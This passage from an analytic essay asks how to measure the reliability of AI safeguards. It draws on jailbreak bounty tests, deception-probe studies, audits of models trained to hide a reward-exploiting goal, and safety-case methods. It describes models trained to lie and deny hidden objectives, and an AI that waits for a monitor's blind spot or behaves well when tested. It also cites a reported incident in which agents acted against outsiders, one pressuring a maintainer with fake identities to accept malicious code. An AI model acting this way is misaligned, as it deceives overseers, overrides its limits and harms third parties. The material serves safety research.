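To test the 2025 prototype, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards that works on nearly all questions in a field. Testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports of attacks. None contained all ten answers with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give, but nine contained more than six answers at that level.

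The later filters were tested automatically instead. They blocked 95 percent of 5,681 attempts, or 1.3 nines, while the model without filters blocked 14 percent. The attempts were of kinds that Anthropic had kept out of the filters' training, but they all targeted the same ten questions.

Testers of the newer system made about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours to get it to answer eight questions. They found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got more than five answers with at least half the detail. Many of the attempts were steps in developing a single attack, and an attack that works can be used again, so one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts does not imply a reliability of 99.9995 percent.

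Cunningham and colleagues report that this was the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities among four systems they tested. However, the evidence that this system improved on the one just before it is weak. Testers found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on the earlier system. At the same rate, they would find one or none in 198,000 attempts about half the time.

Because the filters block answers automatically, these tests cover both detection and action. They don't show whether blocking is enough to stop a catastrophe, since someone who is refused may find the information elsewhere, and the incomplete answers that get through may be sufficient for some purposes.

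Tests of lie detectors usually cover detection alone. A reader of Nanda's post said a probe from Apollo Research was 95 to 99 percent accurate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-examined Apollo's method in *Did you lie?*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The published detection rate was 96 percent at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. However, the probe judges a whole answer by its average score, and the released code set the threshold using scores for single tokens. With the threshold corrected, the detection rate fell to 73.2 percent. A false-positive rate of 1 percent would also produce 10,000 false alarms in a million honest answers.

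The detection rate in that test is the share of deceptive answers caught when a model was playing a role. A model that has learned to hide something during training may be harder to catch, so Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something. One model believed the user was a woman and used feminine grammar when translating the user's words into French, but it denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only the false answers where the model's written reasoning showed that it believed otherwise, because a model that believes a falsehood isn't lying when it repeats it.

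They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers correctly passed, for which guessing scores 50 percent.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 85% | 52% |
| A new probe that reads the model's activity when someone asks whether it lied | 81% | 65% |
| A classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

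A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 82 percent on the trained models, partly because the researchers had discarded any lies that the reasoning didn't reveal.

Encouragingly, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 models told to lie. Nobody has shown that this holds for models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, and their example of such a claim requires only 95 percent probability. They think the detectors could still be useful as part of a wider audit.

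*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) also reports that probes with nearly perfect benchmark scores fail when conditions change. Training them on more varied styles of writing restored their performance on unfamiliar styles, to an AUROC of about 0.98. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a random deceptive answer a higher score than a random honest one, so it isn't a detection rate. If the scores follow bell curves as before, a probe with an AUROC of 0.98 detects only about 43 percent of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

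A detection rate for alignment audits would rest on far fewer trials. In the planted-fault exercise that Amodei described, the model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that its makers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to refuse to confess. The exercise's success rate would be the share of teams that found the fault, with every team working on the same model. It would measure detection before release, in conditions made easier because every team knew there was something to find.

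Real auditors don't know that, so they also need a low false-positive rate. Asking the model directly is a poor method. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions to an ordinary model, Llama 3.3 70B, and it falsely confessed on about a fifth of them, for example by claiming to have a hidden objective. A version with a real hidden objective denied most accurate descriptions of that objective, but confessed to a plan to take over the world that it didn't have.

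False alarms are less of a problem in an audit than in a monitor, because dangerous models are probably less rare than dangerous actions. If 5 of 100 model versions are dangerous, an audit that catches nearly all of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest raises about 15 alarms, a third of them real. With so few alarms, a company could spend weeks investigating each one.

| Test | Denominator | Steps measured |
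|---|---|---|
| Filters in Sharma and colleagues, automated test | 5,681 attempts at ten questions | Detection and blocking |
| Filters in Cunningham and colleagues | About 198,000 attempts, or 1,736 hours | Detection and blocking, against people who adapt |
| Probes in Cooney and colleagues | Answers from models told or trained to lie | Detection |
| Planted-fault audit | A few teams, one model | Detection before release |

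None of these denominators is a number of demands. Nobody has measured how often people act correctly on a true alarm about a dangerous AI, or how often their action is enough to stop a catastrophe.

### Opponents who choose the cases

An average failure rate is a good guide when cases arise by chance, but an attacker chooses them. Suppose a filter blocks 999 out of 1,000 known attacks. Someone who tries them one after another will eventually find the one that works and can keep using it. The filter then fails against that person nearly every time, even though it still blocks 99.9 percent of the 1,000 attacks.

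For this reason, a better measure of a safeguard against an intelligent opponent is the effort needed to find a failure. In tests of Anthropic's newer system, the person who found the serious vulnerability reported spending 30 hours on it, while all the testers together spent 1,736 hours. The 30-hour figure understates the system's strength because it leaves out the time spent by everyone who tried and failed.

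If testers find such vulnerabilities at a constant rate of one per 1,736 hours, an equally skilled attacker who spends 100 hours has a 5.6 percent chance of finding one:

1 − e^(−100/1,736) ≈ 0.056

If fifty attackers each spend 100 hours, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and that person can tell the others. The rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single discovery. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from one vulnerability per 310 hours to one per 69,000.

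The testers may also have been less skilled or less determined than a serious attacker. For the previous system, no tester in Anthropic's reward programme found an attack that worked on every question, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort. When testers find no such attack, the result therefore applies only to attackers with similar skill, time and tools.

An AI with its own aims could be a harder opponent, since it may know a lot about how its monitor works. If the monitor misses only one kind of harmful action and the AI knows which kind, the AI can wait for a chance to take that action. The average detection rate then has almost no bearing on whether the monitor will stop the AI. The AI could also behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested.

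Engineers can estimate the reliability of a power grid by combining the known failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this method is hard to apply to an advanced AI, which doesn't divide neatly into such parts and may develop ways to fail that the analysis doesn't cover. The AI's probability of failure can also change as developers retrain it. Wisakanto and colleagues still think probabilities are worth estimating, but in broad bands such as orders of magnitude. An estimate that a safeguard's chance of failure is somewhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 is too broad to show that it meets a 99.9 percent target.

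Any figure for effort should also include a date, because the effort required changes over time. It can fall as attackers use better AI models to search for weaknesses, or copy in minutes a method that took someone else weeks to find. It can also rise as developers repair the weaknesses they learn about and train better filters.

### From hours of effort to expected harm

If an attack takes 100 hours to find, whether a company can safely release its model still depends on how many people would spend the 100 hours and what they could do afterwards.

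Sharma and colleagues roughly calculated an attacker's chance of getting a detailed answer for every step of building a weapon. They assumed a 60 percent chance at each step, based on their most successful tester, so the chance for ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 percent. They call their model illustrative. It assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful because an attack that works on one question may well work on the next.

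*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller method. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. This one is for a hypothetical company whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. The company must show that the assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm each year.

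Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. The company then pays skilled testers to get the model to answer them and records how long each tester needs. When testers would have lost an account, the company tells them but lets them keep using it, since a real ban would interrupt the search. It then adds the time that a separate team needed to get a new account. This treats a ban as a delay, which is more realistic than assuming that it ends the attack.

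The next step turns time into risk. In each scenario, the expected harm in a year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of serious attempts a year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds. The integral is the average chance of success. The company calculates R without the assistant and then with the assistant and its safeguards, and the difference is the harm that the assistant adds.

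Safeguards lower p(t) by slowing attackers down. If an attacker makes Q requests a day to an unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes an extra time E(r), then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers. At two a day, this would take 30 days with an unprotected assistant. If getting past the safeguards for all 60 adds 60 days, the same work takes 90 days.

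In the invented example below, the safeguards triple the time everything takes. There are ten attempts a year, and each successful attempt kills 1,000 people on average.

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Chance of success without the assistant | With an unprotected assistant | With a protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 90 days | 40% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
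| 360 days | 10% | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| Average chance | | 0.14% | 1.9% | 0.38% |
| Expected deaths a year | | 14 | 190 | 38 |

The unprotected assistant adds 176 expected deaths a year, and the protected one adds 24. The safeguards remove 86 percent of the added harm, which is less than one nine (90 percent). If the attempts are independent, the protected assistant still raises the yearly chance of at least one successful attack by 2.3 percentage points, more than 20 times what an overall 99.9 percent target would allow. The company could pass its own test by setting the limit at 30 deaths, so whether it passes depends on the limit as much as on the safeguards.

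The estimate also depends on guesses about the attackers. If 20 percent of them would persist for a year and only 40 percent would stop after a month, the protected assistant adds 44 expected deaths instead of 24. Experts have to estimate these shares, the number of attempts and the damage. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They admit that some of its assumptions are false, but think a company can choose assumptions that err toward overstating the risk. The argument covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, so the company needs separate evidence that its assistant wouldn't help experts or governments cause greater harm.

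The safety case also covers safeguards that fail after release. Testers keep searching for weaknesses, and the company promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month of learning that the risk is on course to exceed its limit. In an example simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated every safeguard. The risk took three months to cross the limit because attackers still needed time to finish their work, so a one-month response was fast enough.

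That margin exists only for slow attacks. If a model could help someone cause a catastrophe within days, a month would be far too long, and Clymer and colleagues leave this case unsolved. Their argument also assumes that the company notices the jailbreak, but an attacker who keeps the jailbreak secret could finish before the month starts.

### How often an agent tries

Clymer and colleagues need experts to guess how often people will attempt an attack. Some direct evidence now exists for AI agents that cause trouble on their own. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test of how well agents could break into simulated computer networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

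Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
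| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Because the filters were off, these figures are evidence about how often demands arise, not how often safeguards fail. The 19 actions weren't strictly demands, since none would have led to a catastrophe. They are closer to the serious attempts that a developer can count.

The 8 percent overall rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without exceeding the task's limits. The ten runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI also can't yet tell to what extent the agents believed they were acting in the real world.

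Still, the trial shows that attempts can be common when a capable agent has a difficult goal and open access to the internet. If 1,000 similar runs produced unsanctioned action at the same rate, safeguards would have to stop about 82 of them. The safeguards in the first example, which have a 94 percent chance of success, would fail in about five of those 82. Safeguards that were 99.9 percent reliable would have roughly an 8 percent chance of failing at least once.

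The trial also shows why detection has to come in time. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, when AISI was not monitoring the runs in real time. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. By then, agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days.

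## Doubt about the argument behind the number

A company might calculate that its safeguards fail on 1 demand in 10,000. The calculation assumes that the staged attacks used to test the safeguards resembled real ones, that the company understands how the safeguards interact, and that nobody made an arithmetic mistake. If any of these assumptions is false, the real failure rate could be much higher, and the calculation would look just as convincing.

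Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this worry into a formula. They were writing about disasters that scientists consider extremely unlikely, such as a physics experiment that destroys the Earth. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about it is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The people exposed to a risk need to know P(X), the overall probability of catastrophe, but a safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound.

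For a 99.9 percent target per demand, X is a failure of the safeguard. Suppose the argument is 99 percent likely to be sound, and the safeguard has a 10 percent chance of failing if it isn't. The second term is then

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

This alone uses up the whole 0.1 percent allowance, leaving none for the known ways the safeguard can fail. If the known failures also come to 0.1 percent, the total is about 0.2 percent, twice what the target allows.

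The table shows the most doubt a company can have about the argument if it wants to keep half of the allowance for known failures.

| Chance of failure if the argument is unsound | Largest acceptable chance that it is unsound |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 0.05% |

The first column is harder to estimate. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, and a filter may work well for reasons its builders misunderstood. But a deliberate opponent looks for the cases that the argument overlooked, so the bottom rows are more realistic against a capable AI with its own aims.

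Over repeated demands, this doubt adds to the risk in the same way as a possible hidden defect. A 1 percent chance of a flaw in the argument adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk on one demand, but at most 1 percentage point to the total risk over all demands.

### How often arguments are wrong

Ord and colleagues divide soundness into three parts: the background theory is adequate (T), the model built from it is adequate (M), and the calculations are correct (C). They treat calculation errors as independent of the other two, which gives

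P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

If each factor is 99.5 percent, the argument still has a 1.5 percent chance of being flawed.

All three failures have happened. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory but left one reaction out of their model, so a bomb they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons yielded 15, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one program produced data in imperial units and another processed the data as metric.

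Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate how common serious flaws are. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. The rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones, according to a statistical model. Ord and colleagues consider this a lower bound on the share of papers with serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite hospital studies in which staff got roughly 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results.

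None of these samples consists of safety arguments. A rounding error in a journal article seldom overturns its conclusion, and people who assess a dangerous technology may check their work more carefully than a typical author, though they may also want a particular answer more. So the evidence supports only a rough range for the chance of a serious flaw, perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent or more. A 99.9 percent target allows a 0.1 percent chance of failure. If a flawed argument leads to failure 10 percent of the time, a 0.1 percent chance of a flaw uses a tenth of that allowance, and a 1 percent chance uses all of it.

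### Particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists considered whether it could create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the planet into more of itself. An influential 1999 analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The estimate relied on evidence from cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars we can see.

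That analysis had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give the whole argument about a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the risk it estimated. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a flaw. Survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would exist to observe a place where the disaster had happened. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than 1 in a trillion a year, so the flaw had not made the risk look smaller than it was.

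For the larger collider at CERN, Ord and colleagues started from a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, chosen for illustration. Under that limit, a disaster that would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive could have a probability of at most about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low and concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final.

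This is the weakest part of their case. Most imagined ways of destroying the Earth would be impossible even if nobody had written an argument against them, so a probability far below 0.15 percent may be reasonable. This reasoning doesn't apply to AI safeguards, because every demand on them is a real route to catastrophe.

The formula casts the most doubt on extremely small probabilities. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main study of black holes at CERN, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a figure could be correct if the physics is right, but nobody can be sure enough of the physics to put the chance that it is wrong as low as 10⁻⁴⁰.

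Mangano's study also uses the best remedy, which is to make several arguments. It argued that any black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge, in which case the effects of those made by cosmic rays would already have shown whether they were dangerous. If they could lose it, the fast-growing kinds would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 in 10,000. As with layers of safeguards, much of that gain disappears if the arguments can share a mistake.

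Ord and colleagues accept that their own paper could be wrong too. In their example, a report claims a risk of 1 in a billion, which they would revise to 1 in a million. Someone who thinks there is a 90 percent chance that they are mistaken should still estimate the risk at about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

### The Space Shuttle

Unlike colliders, the Space Shuttle has had a disaster that can be compared with the risk estimates. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, compared NASA's estimates in an appendix to the commission's report. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Feynman noted that, at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to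 lose only one.

The shuttles flew 135 times, and NASA lost two of them, *Challenger* and then *Columbia* in 2003. That is 1 loss in 68 flights, or 1.8 nines. The rate is uncertain with only two losses, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. But two losses are enough to choose between the estimates. The chance of two or more losses in 135 independent flights would have been about 1 in a million if the managers had been right, and 39 percent if the engineers had been right.

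The 24 shuttle flights before *Challenger* was lost couldn't have settled the matter, because at the engineers' figure there was a 79 percent chance that none would end in a loss.

Feynman also showed how the managers' reasoning went wrong. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. In one case the erosion reached about a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and managers called this a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

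Someone could have used the sound-argument formula at the time. If they had given the managers' argument a 90 percent chance of being sound, and used the engineers' 1 in 100 otherwise, they would have estimated a risk of about 1 in 1,000. That is a hundred times the official figure, but only about a fifteenth of the loss rate that followed.

The history of other rockets was a better guide. A range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rockets failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought special care might bring the failure rate of a mature solid rocket below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable with the technology of the time.

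NASA's later assessments were much closer to the engineers' estimates. One from 1995 put the risk a little below 1 in 100. A retrospective analysis near the end of the programme put it at about 1 in 10 for the early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones. At a risk of 1 in 10, NASA would have had only an 8 percent chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, so either it was lucky or the later analysts were too pessimistic.

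People cite the Shuttle because its managers were so wrong, so we can't use it to judge how often official estimates are off by a factor of a thousand. But it does show that a large organisation can make such an error even when its own engineers have a much better estimate.

### Confidence in an AI safety case

A safety case spells out the argument behind a number, so people can ask how likely each part is to be true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tried this with Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield and Rushby developed for safety-critical systems.

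The method has three stages. Developers first build a positive case, in which evidence supports small claims and these together imply the main one. They and outside critics then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them. Finally, the developers list any minor doubts that remain and decide whether the resulting risk is acceptable. The main claim counts as unsupported until they have dealt with every defeater, even if the probabilities elsewhere in the argument are high.

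Confidence here is a degree of belief in the whole argument, whereas the confidence level of a statistical test accounts only for chance in the results. Barrett and colleagues compare it to the confidence one would have in a prediction of sunshine from a forecaster who has been right 19 times out of 20. If a safety case claims that the risk is at most 0.1 percent and readers have 95 percent confidence in that claim, the total risk could be as high as 5.1 percent under the sound-argument formula.

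Barrett and colleagues applied the method to an existing template for an "inability" argument. In this kind of argument, a model is judged safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, here the ability to give serious help with cyberattacks. The main claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The two supporting claims are that the model, even without safeguards, wouldn't give attackers extra help with conventional attacks, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

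Nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of. Part of the second claim therefore depends on the company noticing a new kind of attack and taking the model offline within seven days. Barrett and colleagues gave the steps probabilities for illustration:

| Claim | Probability, given the evidence |
|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day | 60% |
| The company updates its safety case within five days | 90% |
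| The company takes the model offline within one more day | 80% |

The argument also needs four side-claims, for example that a successful emergency drill resembled a real emergency. One defeater for this side-claim is that executives may not follow the procedure if shutting down the model would lose them money. Multiplying the probabilities of all seven parts gives 20 percent confidence in the seven-day claim. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each part and subtracts the total from 100 percent, gives zero confidence.

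These results mean that the argument does little to show that the company would respond within seven days, not that the model has an 80 or 100 percent chance of causing harm.

For 95 percent confidence in this fragment, each of its seven parts would need about 99.3 percent confidence. For 99.9 percent, each would need about 99.986 percent, a doubt of about 1 in 7,000. A complete safety case has many more parts. If it had a hundred, reaching 99.9 percent would require the doubt about each to be no more than about 1 in 100,000.

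Getting credible probabilities for the individual parts was harder than combining them. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method in which 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the experts, such as economists and policy analysts. On 100 forecasting questions whose answers were known, its forecasts were better calibrated than those of the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus. The researchers then used the method on eight possible defeaters of the cyber argument. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62 and 73 percent. The eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning, got 19 percent.

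Repeated runs differed by only a few percentage points. But 50 copies of one model share its errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. Even an error of a few points would make 99.3 percent confidence indistinguishable from 97 percent.

Barrett and colleagues also found that a thorough safety case may score worse than a careless one, because every additional claim lowers the total. Assurance 2.0 lets analysts adjust for this by hand, which makes the result more subjective. Multiplying also assumes that the claims are independent, although all three steps of the seven-day response may depend on the same team and budget. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim could raise confidence, but the fragment had none.

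In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 safety practitioners viewed quantitative confidence methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves think the absolute values mean little and recommend using them to compare arguments or to find an argument's weakest part. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether anyone can reach the confidence that the most serious harms require, but they found that the attempt improved the safety case. Outside critics are especially useful for improving it. Barrett and colleagues mention a missile defence system in which an external review found a risk of accidental launch.

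### What safety engineers find missing

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin the case when they begin the design, and revise it until the system is retired. They identify hazards, remove or reduce them, and record why they accept what remains. Most AI safety cases instead start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues object that an aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and that flying it without a crash is only part of the evidence.

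They also criticise the template that Barrett and colleagues used, because it attaches evidence directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of new cyberattacks, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues had added some of the missing steps, so the criticism applies more to the original template than to their version.

The objection to relying on tests of a finished model matters for P(A) because a single flaw, such as the model recognising when it is being tested, can invalidate a case that depends entirely on them. Evidence about what went into the training data, how training rewarded the model and who could override a safety decision might still hold despite that flaw, and would then provide a partly independent argument.

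Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with a safety case covering deceptive models and AI help with weapons of mass destruction, using evidence from development, release and later monitoring. The example is a basic sketch built from other people's research, and they haven't shown it would detect a danger that existing safety cases miss. They also expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to struggle with advanced AI. Their criticism is a good reason to distrust a high P(A) based on tests alone, but following their advice wouldn't give a company a way to calculate P(A).

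### The objection to probabilities of AI catastrophe

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no model can estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong. If they are right, two terms in the sound-argument formula are always guesses. They made this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which mainly criticizes forecasts of human extinction from AI. They reposted it in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in October 2026 with a new preface.

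They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has such a theory of AI progress and politics. The third is personal judgment, which varies widely. The 3 percent estimate of extinction from AI this century was the median among AI experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median specialist forecaster put the risk at 0.38 percent.

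Track records also cannot identify the best judge of a very small risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95 percent chance of scoring higher.

They conclude that a government can't justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on publishing a model's weights, with a number that its citizens may reasonably reject. In the preface, they add that they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone and that they favour quantitative forecasts in general. Narayanan advises a panel that makes such forecasts.

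In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two longtime critics of apocalyptic claims about the environment recommend examining the routes to disaster and the assumptions behind each number. They also want the debate to focus on catastrophes short of extinction. They note that a 2025 RAND study ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. A safeguard that prevented such a war would be valuable whatever the probability of extinction.

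Molly Hickman, who works at Metaculus, wrote the main reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that everyone who makes policy relies on some estimate of risk, and that words such as "negligible" only hide it. Numbers let people see how far they disagree and what would change their minds. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at 1 in a million but would raise it to 1 in 1,000 if a cyberattack shut down the American power grid. This person considers such an attack 1 percent likely. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of a 1 in 1,000 risk already implies an overall risk of at least 1 in 100,000. The mistake supports her argument, since nobody could have caught it if the person had said only "negligible".

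Her best example of a useful forecast is weaker. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and 70 percent two weeks before the invasion. But such a war had many precedents, and the question was settled within months. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of this kind.

Forecasts of smaller disasters might provide a check. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI causes losses of various sizes, from a thousand deaths to a tenth of humanity. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses against what happens. Ord and colleagues recommend the same test for risk estimates. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, doubts that it would work for AI, because there are too few deaths to establish a trend, and any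 trend would describe today's systems rather than the ones people fear.

Uncertainty doesn't favour inaction either. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the original AI Snake Oil essay, pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. *We're all going to die?*, from Hegemon, a political scientist's newsletter, offers a fair compromise by accepting such percentages as long as everyone understands them as personal confidence rather than lottery odds.

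### Forecasts and targets

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a 3 percent forecast of extinction has no validated method behind it. Much less of their argument applies to a target for a defined safeguard. A target is a limit that somebody chooses, so it doesn't have to predict anything. Whether a safeguard meets that limit is a factual question, and some safeguards have relevant cases to count. The two imaginary forecasters would need a hundred million forecasts because few events fall in the range where they differ. But testers can stage the same kind of attack on a filter repeatedly, and about 3,000 attacks without a failure would support a claim that the filter stops 99.9 percent of such attacks. An official could explain that evidence to the public.

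The objection applies again when the target covers the overall risk, because someone has to estimate how often demands will arise. It also applies to a safeguard against superintelligence. Nobody has a sample of superintelligent opponents to test the safeguard against, so a 99.9 percent claim would depend on the same kind of judgment as a forecast of extinction.

A government that distrusts all such forecasts can still set a conditional target, which assumes that a demand will occur. This avoids estimating the chance of a demand, but if demands are rare, the government may pay for far more reliability than it needs.

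## Judging a safeguard that falls short of the target

A government could require a company to meet a 99.9 percent target before releasing a powerful AI system. A research funder could use the same scale to judge which safeguards deserve more work. A monitor that stops 90 percent of catastrophes would fail the government's requirement, but building it may still reduce risk more than anything else the funder could pay for.

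### What each nine adds

Suppose a catastrophe that would kill everyone has a 10 percent chance of happening without safeguards. With a safeguard, the remaining risk is that 10 percent multiplied by the probability that the safeguard fails.

| Reliability | Remaining risk | Reduction from the last nine | Expected lives saved by the last nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 10% | – | – |
| 90% | 1% | 9 points | 738 million |
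| 99% | 0.1% | 0.9 points | 74 million |
| 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.09 points | 7 million |

A safeguard with a 90 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe prevents 90 percent of the expected harm, and raising that chance to 99.9 percent prevents another 9.9 percent. The increase matters mainly for whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk without a safeguard is 10 percent and the limit is 0.1 percent, a 90 percent safeguard leaves a risk of 1 percent, ten times the limit, and a 99 percent safeguard just meets it.

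Seven million lives is still a lot, so the third nine could be worth a great deal of money, but the same money might do more against another danger. If that danger has a 2 percent chance of killing everyone and no safeguards, a first nine there removes 1.8 percentage points of risk, twice as much as the second nine in the table. Later nines may also cost more. In a comment on Steven Byrnes's essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, someone who worked on large cloud computing systems said that after about three nines, the expense and other drawbacks of each further one rise much faster than the benefit. Those drawbacks include slower development and fewer features.

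A safeguard's value also depends on what is already in place. A probe that catches half of the attacks that every other safeguard misses will halve the remaining risk, even though a safeguard that stopped only 50 percent of attacks would fall far short of the target alone. Nanda argues for keeping interpretability in the portfolio because its errors may differ from those of black-box methods, so it may catch attacks they miss.

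How much a weak safeguard helps depends on whether anyone enforces the risk limit. If regulators strictly enforce a limit of 0.1 percent, raising the safeguard's reliability from zero to 90 percent prevents no deaths, because the system still can't be launched. Raising it to 99 percent allows the launch, which increases the risk from zero to 0.1 percent in exchange for the technology's benefits. If nobody enforces the limit and the company would launch anyway, raising reliability from zero to 90 percent cuts the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent.

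### When safer systems lead people to take more risk

Economists use the term risk compensation for people's tendency to take more risk when something becomes safer. An AI company might run more copies of a safer model, let it work longer without review, or release a more capable one. If exposure to danger rises by a factor m and the safeguard fails with probability q, the expected number of catastrophes changes by a factor of

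m × q

The benefit disappears when m reaches 1/q.

| Reliability | Rise in exposure that cancels the benefit | Risk if exposure triples, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 15% |
| 90% | 10-fold | 3% |
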